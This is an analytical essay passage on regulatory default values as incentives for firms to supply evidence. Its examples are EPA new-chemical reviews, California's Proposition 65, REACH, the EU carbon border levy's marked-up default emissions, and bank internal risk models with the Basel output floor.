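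EPA deliberately sets these defaults high. In a 2022 webinar for companies, *TSCA New Chemical Engineering Outreach Initiative to Increase Transparency and Reduce Rework*, EPA officials explained that they aim to estimate a high-end exposure, at or above the 90th percentile. They prefer well-supported data from the company, followed by industry-wide scenarios and the agency's past assessments of the same company and use, then standard models and default values, and finally engineers' judgement.

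The webinar's examples show how much documentation a company needs. One company wanted to prove that a powder contained no particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. It sent a blurry graph with text in a foreign language and no description of the test, and the EPA kept its default. Another company sent raw results from two independent laboratories for ten samples taken while workers were unloading the powder, and the EPA removed that exposure from its assessment. A fabric dye supplier claimed without evidence that only 2% of the dye would wash out into the wastewater, so the EPA used its standard figure of 25%.

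Some of the evidence was much cheaper than a laboratory study. One company asserted that workers at a customer's plant would not be exposed to dust, but the EPA did not accept this until the company sent photographs of each step of a sealed transfer system. Another company had not said where the waste from cleaning its equipment went. The EPA counted the same waste three times, as if all of it went into water, all of it to an incinerator and all of it to landfill. After the company and its waste contractor sent letters, with supporting documents about the site, the EPA counted incineration alone.

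The companies in these cases already knew the facts, or could get them from a customer, and only had to pass them on. Assuming by default that workers inhale dust can also make a workplace safer, since a company may enclose its process so that it can send photographs as evidence. But the photographs don't show whether the powder is toxic, and a company that can avoid restrictions by showing that nobody inhales the chemical has less reason to find out whether inhaling it is harmful.

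Companies often send the evidence needed to reduce a default too late. EPA's *Analysis of Engineering Information Submitted for TSCA Section 5 New Chemicals Submissions* (2022) examined 94 cases in which companies had added engineering details after their first submission. It found that EPA had reassessed about 30% of all submissions at least once for such reasons, and some five times. In one case, a company first claimed, without explanation, that its customer's plant would produce no dust. When EPA kept its default, the company described the plant's dust filter, which was 87% efficient, and the agency lowered its estimate. Keeping the default led the company to support a more believable figure than zero, but the extra rounds added five to seven months to the review.

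Industry lawyers complain that good data don't always persuade the EPA to relax a default. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, writing in National Law Review's *EPA Publishes Default Values Used in New Chemical Risk Assessments under TSCA* (2025), welcomed the list of defaults but thought it more important to know when the EPA would depart from it. The firm had seen the agency keep a generic scenario after a company supplied data to refine it, and had also seen it replace a scenario with an even more cautious one. It called such cases "not uncommon" and objected that the guidance didn't define adequate substantiation.

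It is hard to judge how serious this is. The firm advises chemical companies and gave no count of the refusals, some of which may have involved evidence like the blurry graph. But the EPA also chose and edited its own examples. In 2022 it advised companies that data should be reliable and representative, and that a single measurement is unlikely to be enough, but it didn't say how many would be. In the inequality, an unexplained refusal lowers p for every later applicant. A company might still submit a few photographs, but it would be more reluctant to carry out a year of air monitoring.

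### A duty to warn

Environmental activists wrote Proposition 65, and California's voters adopted it in 1986. The state keeps a list of chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business with ten or more employees may not knowingly expose anyone to a listed chemical without first giving a "clear and reasonable warning". The attorney general or any private person acting in the public interest can sue over a violation. Penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation.

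The business can avoid warning people if it shows that the exposure poses no significant risk. For a carcinogen, the regulations generally set the threshold at one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for their whole lives. The business bears the entire burden of proof. In 2001 a California appeals court considered a suit against dentists who hadn't warned patients about the mercury in their fillings. The plaintiffs offered no evidence that the fillings were harmful, and the court held that they didn't need any, because the dentists had to prove that the risk was insignificant.

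Karkkainen, who treats Proposition 65 as the model case of a regulatory penalty default, thinks that factories fear uncertainty about compliance more than the warnings. A factory that releases a listed chemical into the air has to work out who is breathing it and how to reach them. It can put up signs, write to the neighbours or advertise in a newspaper, but a jury may later decide that it warned the wrong neighbourhood. It can try to prove that nobody faces a significant risk, but an ordinary factory may not have the expertise, and its evidence must be as sound as the science used to list the chemical.

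California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment can publish a safe level for a chemical, and a business that keeps exposures below that level doesn't have to warn anyone. The business only has to measure how much of the chemical people receive, without having to defend a theory of how it causes cancer.

Proposition 65 does nothing, however, about a chemical that nobody has studied. The state can list a chemical only once there is evidence that it causes cancer or reproductive harm, and until then no business has to warn or prove anything. The law pressures companies to find out how much of a known hazard is safe, but gives them no reason to find out whether an unlisted chemical is hazardous. The manufacturer of such a chemical is in the position Wagner described, since a good test result wouldn't help it and a bad one might get the chemical listed.

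### Nearly 300 safe levels

Karkkainen reported in 2006 that California had set nearly 300 safe levels, far faster and more cheaply than conventional regulators do, largely because industry cooperated to an unusual degree. Under Proposition 65, a company wants the agency to set a safe level, so it has reason to hand over data and help justify one, whereas under most laws it gains if the agency never sets a standard. A review panel judged that by federal standards the law had brought "100 years of progress" in assessing hazards and exposures.

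The explanation is plausible, but there are reasons to be careful with the number. One of Karkkainen's sources, a 1997 student article by Michael Barsa, had already put the total at nearly 300, so either the count was out of date by 2006 or the pace had fallen sharply after the first decade. Another source, David Roe, helped write Proposition 65.

The comparison with federal standards is also a little unfair. Companies sue over federal limits because those limits force them to act, whereas a Californian safe level only exempts them from giving a warning, and a company that dislikes the level can still try to prove a different one in court. So it is not very surprising that, according to Barsa, none of the levels had provoked a legal challenge. An agency can also work much faster when it doesn't have to show that its number is affordable or technically feasible.

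Not every safe level depended on new research. In 1992, Californian officials used a shortcut to calculate a batch of them from a published database of animal cancer tests. The law deserves some credit for turning existing results into numbers that businesses could use, but that is different from getting companies to run experiments. Showing that Proposition 65 caused new testing would require comparing listed chemicals with similar unlisted ones to see whether companies studied the listed ones more.

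Supporters also credit Proposition 65 with cutting pollution. According to Roe's figures, which Karkkainen cites, releases of carcinogens into the air fell by 85% in California and by about 50% nationwide between 1988 and 1997. The law may well explain part of the difference.

Proposition 65 probably isn't the only reason California did better than the rest of the country. Karkkainen mentions other possible causes, including ordinary pollution limits, changing attitudes in industry and a federal law that made factories publish their emissions. The federal law applied everywhere, so it can't by itself explain the difference. But California also had its own programme from 1987, which made factories list their toxic air emissions and assess the risks to their neighbours. Comparing two percentages can't separate the effects of two Californian laws that began about a year apart.

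The measurements were also rough. According to Wagner, an EPA review of reported 1996 emissions found that factories used monitoring data less than 20% of the time and relied mostly on purchase and inventory records. Some types of facility reported only about half of their true releases to the air. If reporting got worse over time, or was worse in some states than in others, part of the apparent fall could be due to underreporting.

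Even if the law caused most of the fall in emissions, cutting emissions does not in itself produce evidence. A factory that installs better equipment may never learn how dangerous its old emissions were. Its neighbours still benefit, and many would probably prefer cleaner air to a study.

### A margin of 1,000 that stays at 1,000

For reproductive toxicants, unlike carcinogens, Proposition 65 requires a business to show that the exposure would have no observable effect even if it were 1,000 times as large. In practice, officials take the highest dose that had no effect in a suitable study and divide it by 1,000. The factor of 1,000 is written into the statute, so regulators can't lower it, however good the evidence.

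Measurements like those that lowered the EPA's factor for boron from 100 to 66 would not lower Proposition 65's factor of 1,000. Even if a company proved that people are no more sensitive than rats and that pregnant women barely differ from one another, the permitted exposure would stay the same. The margin is fixed, like the FDA's rule on carcinogenic food additives.

Evidence can still change the other parts of the calculation. If the best available study found no effect at 10 milligrams a day, the permitted exposure is 0.01 milligrams. A better study that found no effect at 20 would double that limit. A company can also study how much of the chemical its customers take in. In 2015 a California appeals court sided with makers of baby food and fruit juice who had sold products containing traces of lead without a warning. Their experts had averaged people's exposure over several days, instead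 of assuming that people consumed a serving every day, and the average was below the state's safe level.

A fixed margin thus redirects research more than it prevents it, because companies study what they are allowed to argue about. Fixing the margin may be reasonable if lawmakers distrust arguments about how people differ from animals, but it is odd for a margin as large as 1,000, which leaves a lot of room for evidence to show that it is too big.

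For carcinogens, the acceptable risk of one in 100,000 generally stays fixed too, but the dose that carries this risk depends on evidence of the chemical's potency. A company's study showing that a chemical is only a tenth as potent as officials thought would raise the safe level tenfold, so the company can benefit fully from its finding.

### Cheaper ways out than testing

The most common complaint about Proposition 65 is that it fills California with needless warnings. A business faces no penalty for an unnecessary warning but can be sued for failing to post a required one, so a cautious manager puts up the sign. If a sign in a car park costs a few dollars and drives nobody away, the business does almost as well by posting it as by showing that it isn't needed, and a risk assessment is a waste of money. People also stop reading warnings when they are everywhere, which further reduces the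 business a company might lose by posting one.

Coffee nearly had to carry a Proposition 65 warning because roasting the beans creates acrylamide, a listed carcinogen that also forms in fried and baked foods. In 2018, after years of litigation, a Los Angeles judge found that the coffee companies had failed to prove that the risk was insignificant. State officials then reviewed studies of coffee drinkers, found the evidence persuasive, and exempted coffee by regulation in 2019.

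Warnings on consumer products have more effect than signs, because shoppers can buy something else. Karkkainen reports that manufacturers responded by taking lead out of taps, ceramics, crystal glasses and the foil on wine bottles. For lead, this was clearly a good outcome, because it was already known to be poisonous.

Reformulation is riskier when less is known about the substitute. California listed bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics and can linings, as a reproductive toxicant in 2015. Some manufacturers had already replaced it with bisphenol S, a close chemical relative, which the state added to the list at the end of 2023. Wagner argues more generally that if regulators act only on well-studied substances, companies will shift towards unstudied ones.

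A company that is sued can also settle. Private plaintiffs keep a quarter of any civil penalty and can recover their lawyers' fees, so small cases are worth bringing. In a hypothetical case, a company is confident that its product is safe enough and has an 80% chance of winning in court. Its defense would cost $300,000 in lawyers and experts. If it lost, it would pay another $500,000 and have to add a warning, losing $100,000 in sales. The expected cost of fighting is therefore $300,000 + 0.2 × $600,000, or $420,000. Settling would cost $60,000 plus the same lost sales, or $160,000. The company settles, and the public gets a warning that is probably unnecessary and no evidence about whether the product is safe enough. Fighting would cost the company less only if the warning threatened more than $425,000 in sales.

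An official safe level makes the burden of proof much cheaper to meet. The company can measure its product for perhaps a few thousand dollars, and a plaintiff who sees a result well below the safe level has little reason to sue. Without an official level, meeting the burden is so expensive that many companies would rather pay to avoid the question. The published levels therefore matter even if companies didn't produce much of the research behind them.

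Federal courts have recently limited Proposition 65 on free-speech grounds. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that California could not force companies to put a cancer warning on glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, because the warning was disputed. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had called glyphosate probably carcinogenic, but the EPA and other regulators disagreed. In May 2025 a federal judge in California reached a similar conclusion about acrylamide in food.

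These rulings protect businesses from having to say something that most regulators think is misleading, which is a fair answer to the complaint about needless warnings. But if the state may not apply its default while scientists disagree, a company no longer has to prove that its product is safe. Research that prolongs the disagreement may be enough to avoid the default. Wagner had warned that companies with a lot at stake will spend money to discredit studies that suggest harm. The rulings make little difference for a chemical like lead, where the science is settled.

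The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, which took effect in 2007, uses a third design. Under its "no data, no market" rule, anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with a file of safety data, and larger quantities require more tests. Companies that register the same substance must share data from animal tests and split the cost, which reduces the temptation to let a competitor pay. Unlike Proposition 65, this design covers chemicals that nobody suspects of harm, and manufacturers can't keep selling a chemical without submitting data on it. But a company can satisfy the rule with a poor file. When the European Chemicals Agency examined several hundred files in 2018, it found important safety information missing from roughly three-quarters of them. The agency picks files that look doubtful, so the share across all files was probably lower. Still,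 these companies had been selling their chemicals in the meantime, often after arguing that a test was unnecessary or submitting results from a similar substance. A ban on selling without data gives companies a strong reason to submit a file, but the quality of the files depends on how often the regulator checks them and what happens to companies whose files fall short.

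## Marked-up default emissions in the EU's carbon border levy

The EU's chemicals law forbids sales without data, but its carbon border levy, which began to apply to imports on 1 January 2026, lets an importer bring in steel without data on how the foreign mill made it. The importer then pays as though the mill emitted more carbon than the average for its country.

Factories in the EU must surrender an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, which gives them a reason to move to countries where emitting is free. The levy, called the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), is meant to remove that reason. Importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity must buy one certificate for each tonne emitted in making the goods, at a price tied to that of EU allowances. Importers of no more than 50 tonnes of goods a year are generally exempt. According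 to the European Commission's review, *Application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025), this exempts about 90% of importers but leaves 99% of the emissions covered.

### Plant data or an official default

The levy's founding law, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023), lets importers of goods other than electricity count emissions in either of two ways. They can use the plant's actual emissions, calculated by dividing the emissions from a production process by the tonnes of goods it yields and adding the emissions from making certain inputs. An accredited verifier must check the result. Or they can use a default value, which needs no evidence from the plant.

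The default emissions value for a product is the exporting country's average for that product plus a mark-up. If the Commission has no reliable data for a country, it uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions for the product. A government therefore has a good reason to send in data if its country's factories are cleaner than that average.

Implementing Regulation 2025/2621, which the Commission adopted in December 2025, contains the defaults. For most goods the mark-up is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. Fertilisers get a lower mark-up. S&P Global reported that the Commission had originally planned to apply the 30% mark-up without phasing it in.

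According to the regulation's preamble, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025), the mark-up is meant to ensure accuracy. Some plants emit more than their country's average, and importers shouldn't be able to use a default that is lower than the true figure. The Commission had trouble checking data from individual foreign plants, so it based the mark-up on how far emissions from EU plants differ from the EU average. It phased the mark-up in to avoid a sudden jump in prices and because there might be too few verifiers in the first years.

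The Commission expected importers to move to actual emissions later, but the stated reasons for the mark-up do not include getting companies to produce evidence. The mark-up resembles toxicology's factor of 100 in this respect, but it can still work as a penalty default for any importer whose supplier emits less than the marked-up figure.

### When verification pays

Suppose a foreign mill emits 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the default before the mark-up is 2.5, and a certificate costs €75.36. In 2026 a 10% mark-up raises the default to 2.75, so an importer without verified data pays for 0.75 tonnes that the mill did not emit. Verified data would save 0.75 × €75.36, or €56.52 per tonne of steel. With a 30% mark-up, the default is 3.25 and the saving is €94.20. The table also shows how much steel the mill must sell to the EU in a year for the savings to cover a €50,000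 verification.

| Mark-up | Default used (tonnes CO2 per tonne of steel) | Saving from verified data (€ per tonne of steel) | Sales at which verification pays (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 37.68 | 1,327 |
| 10% | 2.75 | 56.52 | 885 |
| 20% | 3.00 | 75.36 | 663 |
| 30% | 3.25 | 94.20 | 531 |

Two deductions reduce what importers owe. The first exists because the EU still gives its own producers many allowances free. According to OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote*, the factor that governs this deduction starts at 97.5% in 2026 and falls to 77.5% by 2029. The second is for a carbon price that the producer has paid at home. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that the Commission issued detailed rules for this in November 2026, which explicitly cover Turkey's emissions trading system. An importer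 who relies on default emissions can deduct only an official default carbon price, and only if the Commission has set one for that country. Depending on the country, this may be another reason to get the plant's data verified.

Steel mills have an even stronger financial incentive to provide evidence than companies did for boron or chloroform. A mill that verifies its emissions lowers the levy only on its own steel, so it can undercut competitors that haven't done the same, whereas a company that paid for a boron study helped everyone who wanted a looser limit. The mill can also upload its data once and share them with all its European customers, so the tonnages in the table apply to its total sales to the EU, and no single importer has to buy 885 tonnes.

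Small exporters do worse. If the same mill sells only 300 tonnes a year to the EU, the 30% mark-up overcharges its customers by €28,260, which is less than verification would cost. They will accept the default or buy from a bigger mill, and the Commission won't find out that the smaller one is clean.

### Why the dirtiest mills stay silent

For a mill in the same country that emits 3.5 tonnes per tonne of steel, customers would pay €263.76 per tonne of steel with verified data. With the default, they would pay €207.24 at a 10% mark-up and €244.92 at 30%. Verification would therefore add €56.52 per tonne at the lower mark-up and €18.84 at the higher one, plus the verifier's fee, so the mill would not submit verified data in either case.

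A steelmaker knows roughly how much coal it burns, and it can calculate its emissions in detail and still leave its customers to use the default. Like a firm that is allowed to hide a bad test result, it loses only the cost of measuring if the result is bad.

The default also weakens the mill's incentive to cut its emissions. If it cut them from 3.5 to 3.3 tonnes, its customers would pay the same levy. Under the 10% mark-up, the levy would fall only if the mill's emissions dropped below 2.75 tonnes. A higher mark-up raises that threshold, so a smaller cut would be enough to lower the levy.

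A default near the average therefore does little to reveal the emissions of the worst plants. Imagine a country with five mills of equal size that emit 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 tonnes, and suppose they all sell enough to make verification cheap per tonne. With no mark-up, the default is the true average of 2.5, and only the two cleanest mills verify. The other three emit 3.0 tonnes on average, so the default is too low for the mills that use it, even though it is accurate for the country. A 10% mark-up gets the middle mill to verify, and a 30% mark-up also gets the one that emits 3.0 to do so. The last mill then pays for 3.25 tonnes and emits 3.5. The mark-up would have to reach 40% to stop it from gaining by not verifying, and that would cost the customers of the small clean mill another €18.84 a tonne.

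The Commission has moved some defaults well above the average. EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* describes how the Commission reconsidered figures from its Joint Research Centre after complaints from industry. If the levy's trial period had produced more than 30 data points for a product from a given country, and that country supplied more than 3% of imports, the Commission used the 90th percentile value whenever it was higher than the original default. Few mills can gain by not reporting their actual emissions when the default is that high. These defaults also rely heavily on the trial data, which nobody had verified.

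The next revision, due by December 2027, could undo this. The Commission plans to draw on data from the levy's first full reporting period, but the mills that have submitted verified data by then will mostly be those that emit less than the default. In the example with five mills, the three that verify in 2026 emit 2.0 tonnes on average. If the Commission used that as the new country average, the default would be only 2.6 tonnes, even with a 30% mark-up. The two dirtiest mills would then not verify, and each would pay for 2.6 tonnes. Under the old average and the same mark-up, one would have verified and paid for 3.0 tonnes, and the other would have paid for the default of 3.25. The Commission can avoid this by estimating the emissions of mills that don't verify, for example from national statistics, instead of averaging the data it receives.

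Electricity presents a similar choice. Its default reflects only power from fossil fuels, even for a country such as Albania, which generates all its power from water and sun. An importer can use actual emissions only with a direct contract with the power station, proof that the grid was not congested at the time, and capacity that grid operators have confirmed hour by hour. The European Commission reports complaints that these conditions are difficult or even impossible to meet, so importers can rarely use evidence to replace a harsh default. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2025) would drop the congestion test and base the default on all the power a country generates. That would be fairer to Albania, but it would also lower the default for importers of coal power from a country with both dams and coal plants.

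### Inputs of unknown origin

Many imported goods contain materials from a third country. A factory that makes steel tubes may buy its steel from several places and not know, or not want to say, where a particular batch came from. Suppose the possible countries have default emissions of 2.0, 2.5 and 4.0 tonnes. If steel of unknown origin received the average, about 2.8, a factory that bought from the country with the highest default would benefit from not disclosing the origin.

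The regulation gives an input of unknown origin the default of the country with the highest emissions for that input, in this case 4.0. The preamble says this is meant to stop operators from claiming ignorance to escape a high default. A factory that bought from either of the cleaner countries therefore has a reason to prove it, and one that bought from the dirtiest gains nothing by withholding the origin. The original TSCA, by contrast, often rewarded ignorance.

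The rule places little burden on honest companies because an invoice or a shipping document will often show where the steel came from. Treating every unverified mill as the dirtiest in the world would be much harsher, since a small mill might have no affordable way to prove otherwise. However, the rule doesn't apply to the mill that emits 3.5 tonnes and doesn't report its emissions, because that mill's country is known.

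A rule that relies on the highest value needs accurate tables, and the first ones contained errors. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026) describes the Commission's corrections of July 2026. For two categories of aluminium articles, the value for unknown origin did not match the highest country's default. The Commission had also left out defaults for certain goods from countries including Albania, Gabon and Zambia, so a general value that was as high or higher applied instead. The Commission blamed copying mistakes made in the rush to have the tables ready for January, and backdated the corrections. Importers had not yet bought any certificates, but some had spent half a year planning around the wrong figure.

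Companies can also try to get a lower default by changing their supply chains. The Commission's 2025 proposal would treat artificial changes of this kind as circumvention, and would let the Commission demand further evidence before accepting actual emissions where it sees a high risk of abuse. According to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), the Council and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on strengthening the levy on 1 December 2026.

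Even truthful data can mislead about the levy's effect on the climate. A steelmaker with one clean mill and one dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without reducing its emissions. The Commission requires each plant to average emissions across the production methods it uses for the same type of good, which makes this harder within a plant but not between plants.

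### What the trial period showed

From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers had to report emissions every quarter but paid nothing. In the first three quarters, about 8–11% of them reported actual emissions. The share of imports with actual values rose to 46% in the third quarter of 2024 and 53% by the second quarter of 2025. For consignments of more than 1,000 tonnes, the share rose from 25–31% to 90–93%.

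The Commission presents this as a result of its outreach to companies. It also notes, in a footnote to its report, that the rules allowed defaults only during the first three quarters. After that, importers had to supply actual values or show that they had tried and failed to get them. The jump came exactly when the rule changed, so importers were most likely complying with it. The mark-up can't have caused the jump, because it didn't apply yet. The trial is therefore better evidence for requiring companies to report actual values than for charging them more when they don't.

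Another advantage of mandatory reporting is that the trial data probably include more dirty mills than the verified data from 2026 will, because those mills had no financial reason to withhold their figures during the trial. But nobody verified the trial figures. The Commission found signs that implausible values had fallen by more than half, though plausible values may still be wrong.

### Too few verifiers

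Since January 2026, actual emissions have counted only if an accredited verifier confirms them, and accreditation has come late. In July, SMM's *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags* described a verification bottleneck for Asian exporters of stainless steel. On 24 August, the European Commission (2026) published its guidance for verifiers and the bodies that accredit them, and verifiers could not register in the levy's official database until 1 September. Pollution Online's *TÜV SÜD Receives CBAM Accreditation* (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD, a large German inspection company, received its accreditation on 18 November. Haas (2026) reports in *CARES secures accreditation for EU CBAM verification* that the steel certifier CARES announced its own a week later.

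By the Commission's December 2025 review, only 78 operators of foreign plants had registered in the portal for sharing their data.

A shortage of verifiers makes verification more expensive, or impossible to get in time. If the price in the example doubled to €100,000, the mill would have to sell about 1,770 tonnes to the EU for verification to be worth the price at a 10% mark-up. A mill that can't find a verifier can't replace the default, however clean the mill is, so a higher mark-up would only raise its customers' bills. This is a good argument for starting at 10%. But a low mark-up also reduces demand for verification, which gives firms less reason to start offering it. Announcing the rise to 30% in advance helps, because a firm deciding in 2026 whether to train verifiers can see that its customers will soon need them more.

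The first declarations, covering goods imported during 2026, are due by 30 September 2027. Until importers file them, nobody will know how many will use defaults, how much steel and cement the defaults will cover, or whether the figures from the trial will pass verification. Even then, the mark-up's effect will be hard to isolate. If the use of actual data grows between 2026 and 2028, the cause could be the higher mark-up or the larger number of verifiers. Fertilisers may offer a rough comparison, because their importers also need accredited verifiers but face a smaller mark-up. If fertiliser importers switch to actual data as quickly as steel importers do, the mark-up probably matters less than the supply of verifiers.

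## Bank capital rules and evidence produced by the regulated firm

Importers can replace the EU's default emissions only with figures that an accredited verifier has checked. A large bank that wants to replace the standard estimate of how risky its loans are builds its own statistical model and asks its supervisor to approve it. The bank then uses the model to rate its borrowers, and it needs less capital if the model rates them as safer.

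Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders rather than from depositors and other lenders. A bank that funds €100 of loans with €8 of capital can lose up to €8 and still repay what it owes. Banks tend to want less capital than is good for everybody else, because governments insure deposits and often rescue failing banks, which leaves the public with part of the losses. Regulators therefore set a minimum. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on international standards, which countries write into their own laws.

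### One loan, two weights

A bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, adds up the results, and needs capital of at least 8% of the total, plus various buffers. Since the Basel II standard of 2007, banks have had two ways to get the weights. Under the standard approach, the rules set them, such as 100% for an unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating. Under the internal approach, the bank estimates the chance that the company will fail to repay within a year, and an official formula turns that estimate into a weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose if the company failed to repay.

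Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, give figures for a typical German company loan:

| Approach | Estimated chance of failure | Risk weight | Capital per €100 lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not used | 100% | €8.00 |
| Internal model | 0.38% | 65% | €5.19 |
| Internal model | 0.54% | 76% | €6.09 |

The standard weight is the default margin here, and the bank's model replaces it. Regulators set the formula so that banks using models would need slightly less capital on average, to compensate them for the cost of building the models.

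That cost keeps small banks from using models. If capital costs five percentage points a year more than borrowed money, a bank with €50 billion of loans like the one in the table would free about €1.4 billion of capital by modelling them at 0.38%, and save €70 million a year. A bank with €200 million of such loans would save about €280,000, which might not cover the cost of the staff. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study applied to use models, though those 45 made about half of the loans.

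The supervisor's approval was supposed to keep the models accurate. To get it, a German bank had to show that it had used a model in its own business for at least three years. Each year afterwards, it had to compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes and correct the model if they disagreed. With a few exceptions, it also had to move all its loans to the internal approach, usually within five years, and could not move any back. This rule stopped banks from modelling only their safest loans and keeping the standard weight for the rest, much as a duty to report all results stops a firm from publishing only the good ones.

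### What German banks predicted

Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of loans of €1.5 million or more to check the predictions for 2008 to 2012. Supervisors had approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank used approved models for some loans and standard weights for others. The bank estimated the chance of default for both groups, but only the estimates for loans under an approved model affected its capital requirement.

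For loans under approved models, the banks predicted that 1.8% of borrowers would fail within a year, but 2.6% did. For loans still on standard weights, they predicted 2.6%, and 2.2% failed. The banks therefore underestimated failures only for loans where lower predictions reduced the capital they had to hold. The gap under approved models narrowed as the German economy recovered, but the banks underestimated failures in all five years.

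The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two banks, one of which had already moved the loan to an approved model. For the same company in the same year, estimates of default probability were 22 to 29% lower when they counted towards capital. Weaker models can't explain this gap, because supervisors approved the better ones first. The approved models were better at identifying which borrowers would default, even though they underestimated how many would.

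The errors were also largest where banks benefited most from them. Banks with little capital to spare reported a lower chance of default for the same company than banks with plenty. Under the official formula, a small change in this estimate affects required capital most for the safest borrowers. For the quarter of loans that looked safest, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, but 0.53% did.

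Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. A bank could not change an approved model without permission, but some inputs were matters of judgement, such as the quality of a company's management, and a loan officer could leave out bad news. A more innocent explanation is that the bank most optimistic about a company is likely to offer it the best terms and win its business, so new loans are concentrated where models underestimate risk. But a bank that really thought these borrowers were safer should have charged them less, and in the smaller sample with interest-rate data, banks charged them more (8.8% on average, against 7.9% for loans on standard weights).

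The table shows how much capital the banks would have needed for the unsecured part of these loans if they had used the actual failure rates.

| Estimated chance of failure | Unsecured lending (€ billion) | Capital per €100, as estimated | Capital per €100, from actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | 580 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | 147 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 121 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
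| Above 1.14% | 156 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In total, the requirement would have risen by 76%, from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion. The standard weight of 100% would have required €80.2 billion. The match is partly luck, since the period included a deep recession. Still, the crude default was about right for these loans as a whole, while the much more sophisticated evidence that replaced it led to a requirement that was far too low.

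An earlier study by the Basel Committee had milder results. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) reports that in 2013 the committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical set of governments, banks and companies. If every bank had started with a capital ratio of 10% and used its own estimates, 22 would have stayed within one percentage point of that figure, and the outliers would have moved by as much as two points in either direction. Movement in both directions looks more like honest disagreement than a common bias. But the exercise compared the banks' estimates with one another and not with what borrowers later did, so it could not have detected optimism that all 32 shared.

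The European Central Bank's review of internal models from 2016 to 2021 found errors that mostly understated risk. Arnal and Lannoo report that the review produced more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models reviewed. At a capital requirement of 8%, that is €22 billion of extra capital. Supervisors can evidently correct many errors with enough effort, but this was the largest project they had undertaken, and banks' results still varied widely afterwards.

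### Checking predictions against outcomes

German banks had to compare predictions with outcomes every year, yet nobody noticed the gap. Behn and colleagues point out that supervisors were checking hundreds of models one at a time, whereas the researchers could examine all of them together. If a single model covers 200 of the safest-looking loans, one borrower should default about every eight years at the predicted annual rate of 0.06%, and roughly every year at the actual rate of 0.53%. If one defaults in the first year, the bank can fairly call it bad luck, because there was an 11% chance of at least one default even if the model was right. The bank can also blame a recession, since borrowers tend to default together.

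Supervisors also didn't see the interest rates on individual loans, and those rates might have made them suspicious. A bank has a reason to understate its borrowers' risk when it reports to a supervisor, but it loses money if it understates that risk when it sets an interest rate. Regulators elsewhere could use the same check by asking what a firm assumes about a risk when its own money is at stake.

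Models of trading risk are easier to check because they make a prediction every day, and a bank whose model underestimates losses can face a higher capital charge within a year. The bank estimates a loss that it should exceed on only one day in a hundred, or two or three days in a year of about 250 trading days. Under the traditional Basel test, the capital charge rises if losses exceed the estimate on five or more days, and at ten the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty.

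Modelling risk from market prices works badly for things that hardly ever trade, such as the bonds of a small company. The newer Basel trading rules let a bank model a risk only if it has at least 100 real prices from the past year, or at least 24 with no 90-day period containing fewer than four. Otherwise the bank must assume a severe loss on that risk and hold separate capital against it, with little allowance for offsetting gains elsewhere. The bank can escape this charge by finding more prices, so the charge resembles a penalty default.

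Banks can get enough prices by sharing data. Four banks that each see seven trades a year in the same bond have too few prices separately, but together they have 28, which is enough if the trades are reasonably spread out. A data pool can refuse access to banks that contribute nothing, which avoids the free riding that discouraged research on boron. A big dealer that sees 100 trades on its own has less reason to join, because it already has enough prices and sharing them would help its smaller competitors escape the capital charge too.

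It is too early to tell whether the charge makes banks pool their data, because the trading rules have been delayed. The EU has postponed them until January 2027. UK banks can keep their existing trading models until January 2028, according to Eurofi (2026), and KPMG reports that in June 2026 the British regulator was consulting on changes to the treatment of risks with too few prices. A bank has little reason to pay for a data pool while the charge it would avoid may still change.

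### A floor under the models

Where supervisors can't rely on catching a biased model, they can limit how far any model lowers a bank's capital requirement. The Basel Committee agreed in 2017 on an output floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. In the committee's example, a bank has risk-weighted assets of 76 by its own methods and 140 under the standard approach. The floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5. If required capital is 8% of risk-weighted assets, the bank needs 8.12 instead of 6.08. Under the standard approach it would need 11.2.

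The floor applies to the bank's total risk-weighted assets, so a model can still give one loan a very low risk weight if the weights on others are high enough. But once the total falls to the floor, further evidence that borrowers are safe no longer reduces the capital the bank must hold. This removes the bank's incentive to exaggerate how safe borrowers are, but also its incentive to research their safety honestly.

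The German loans give a rough idea of how much the floor would achieve. If they were one bank's entire business, the floor, at 72.5% of the standard requirement, would be about €58 billion, compared with the €45.6 billion that the models produced. That would close a little over a third of the gap between the models' figure and the standard requirement. The rest would remain because a limit of this kind is designed to allow for modest errors in the evidence, and the errors in these models were large.

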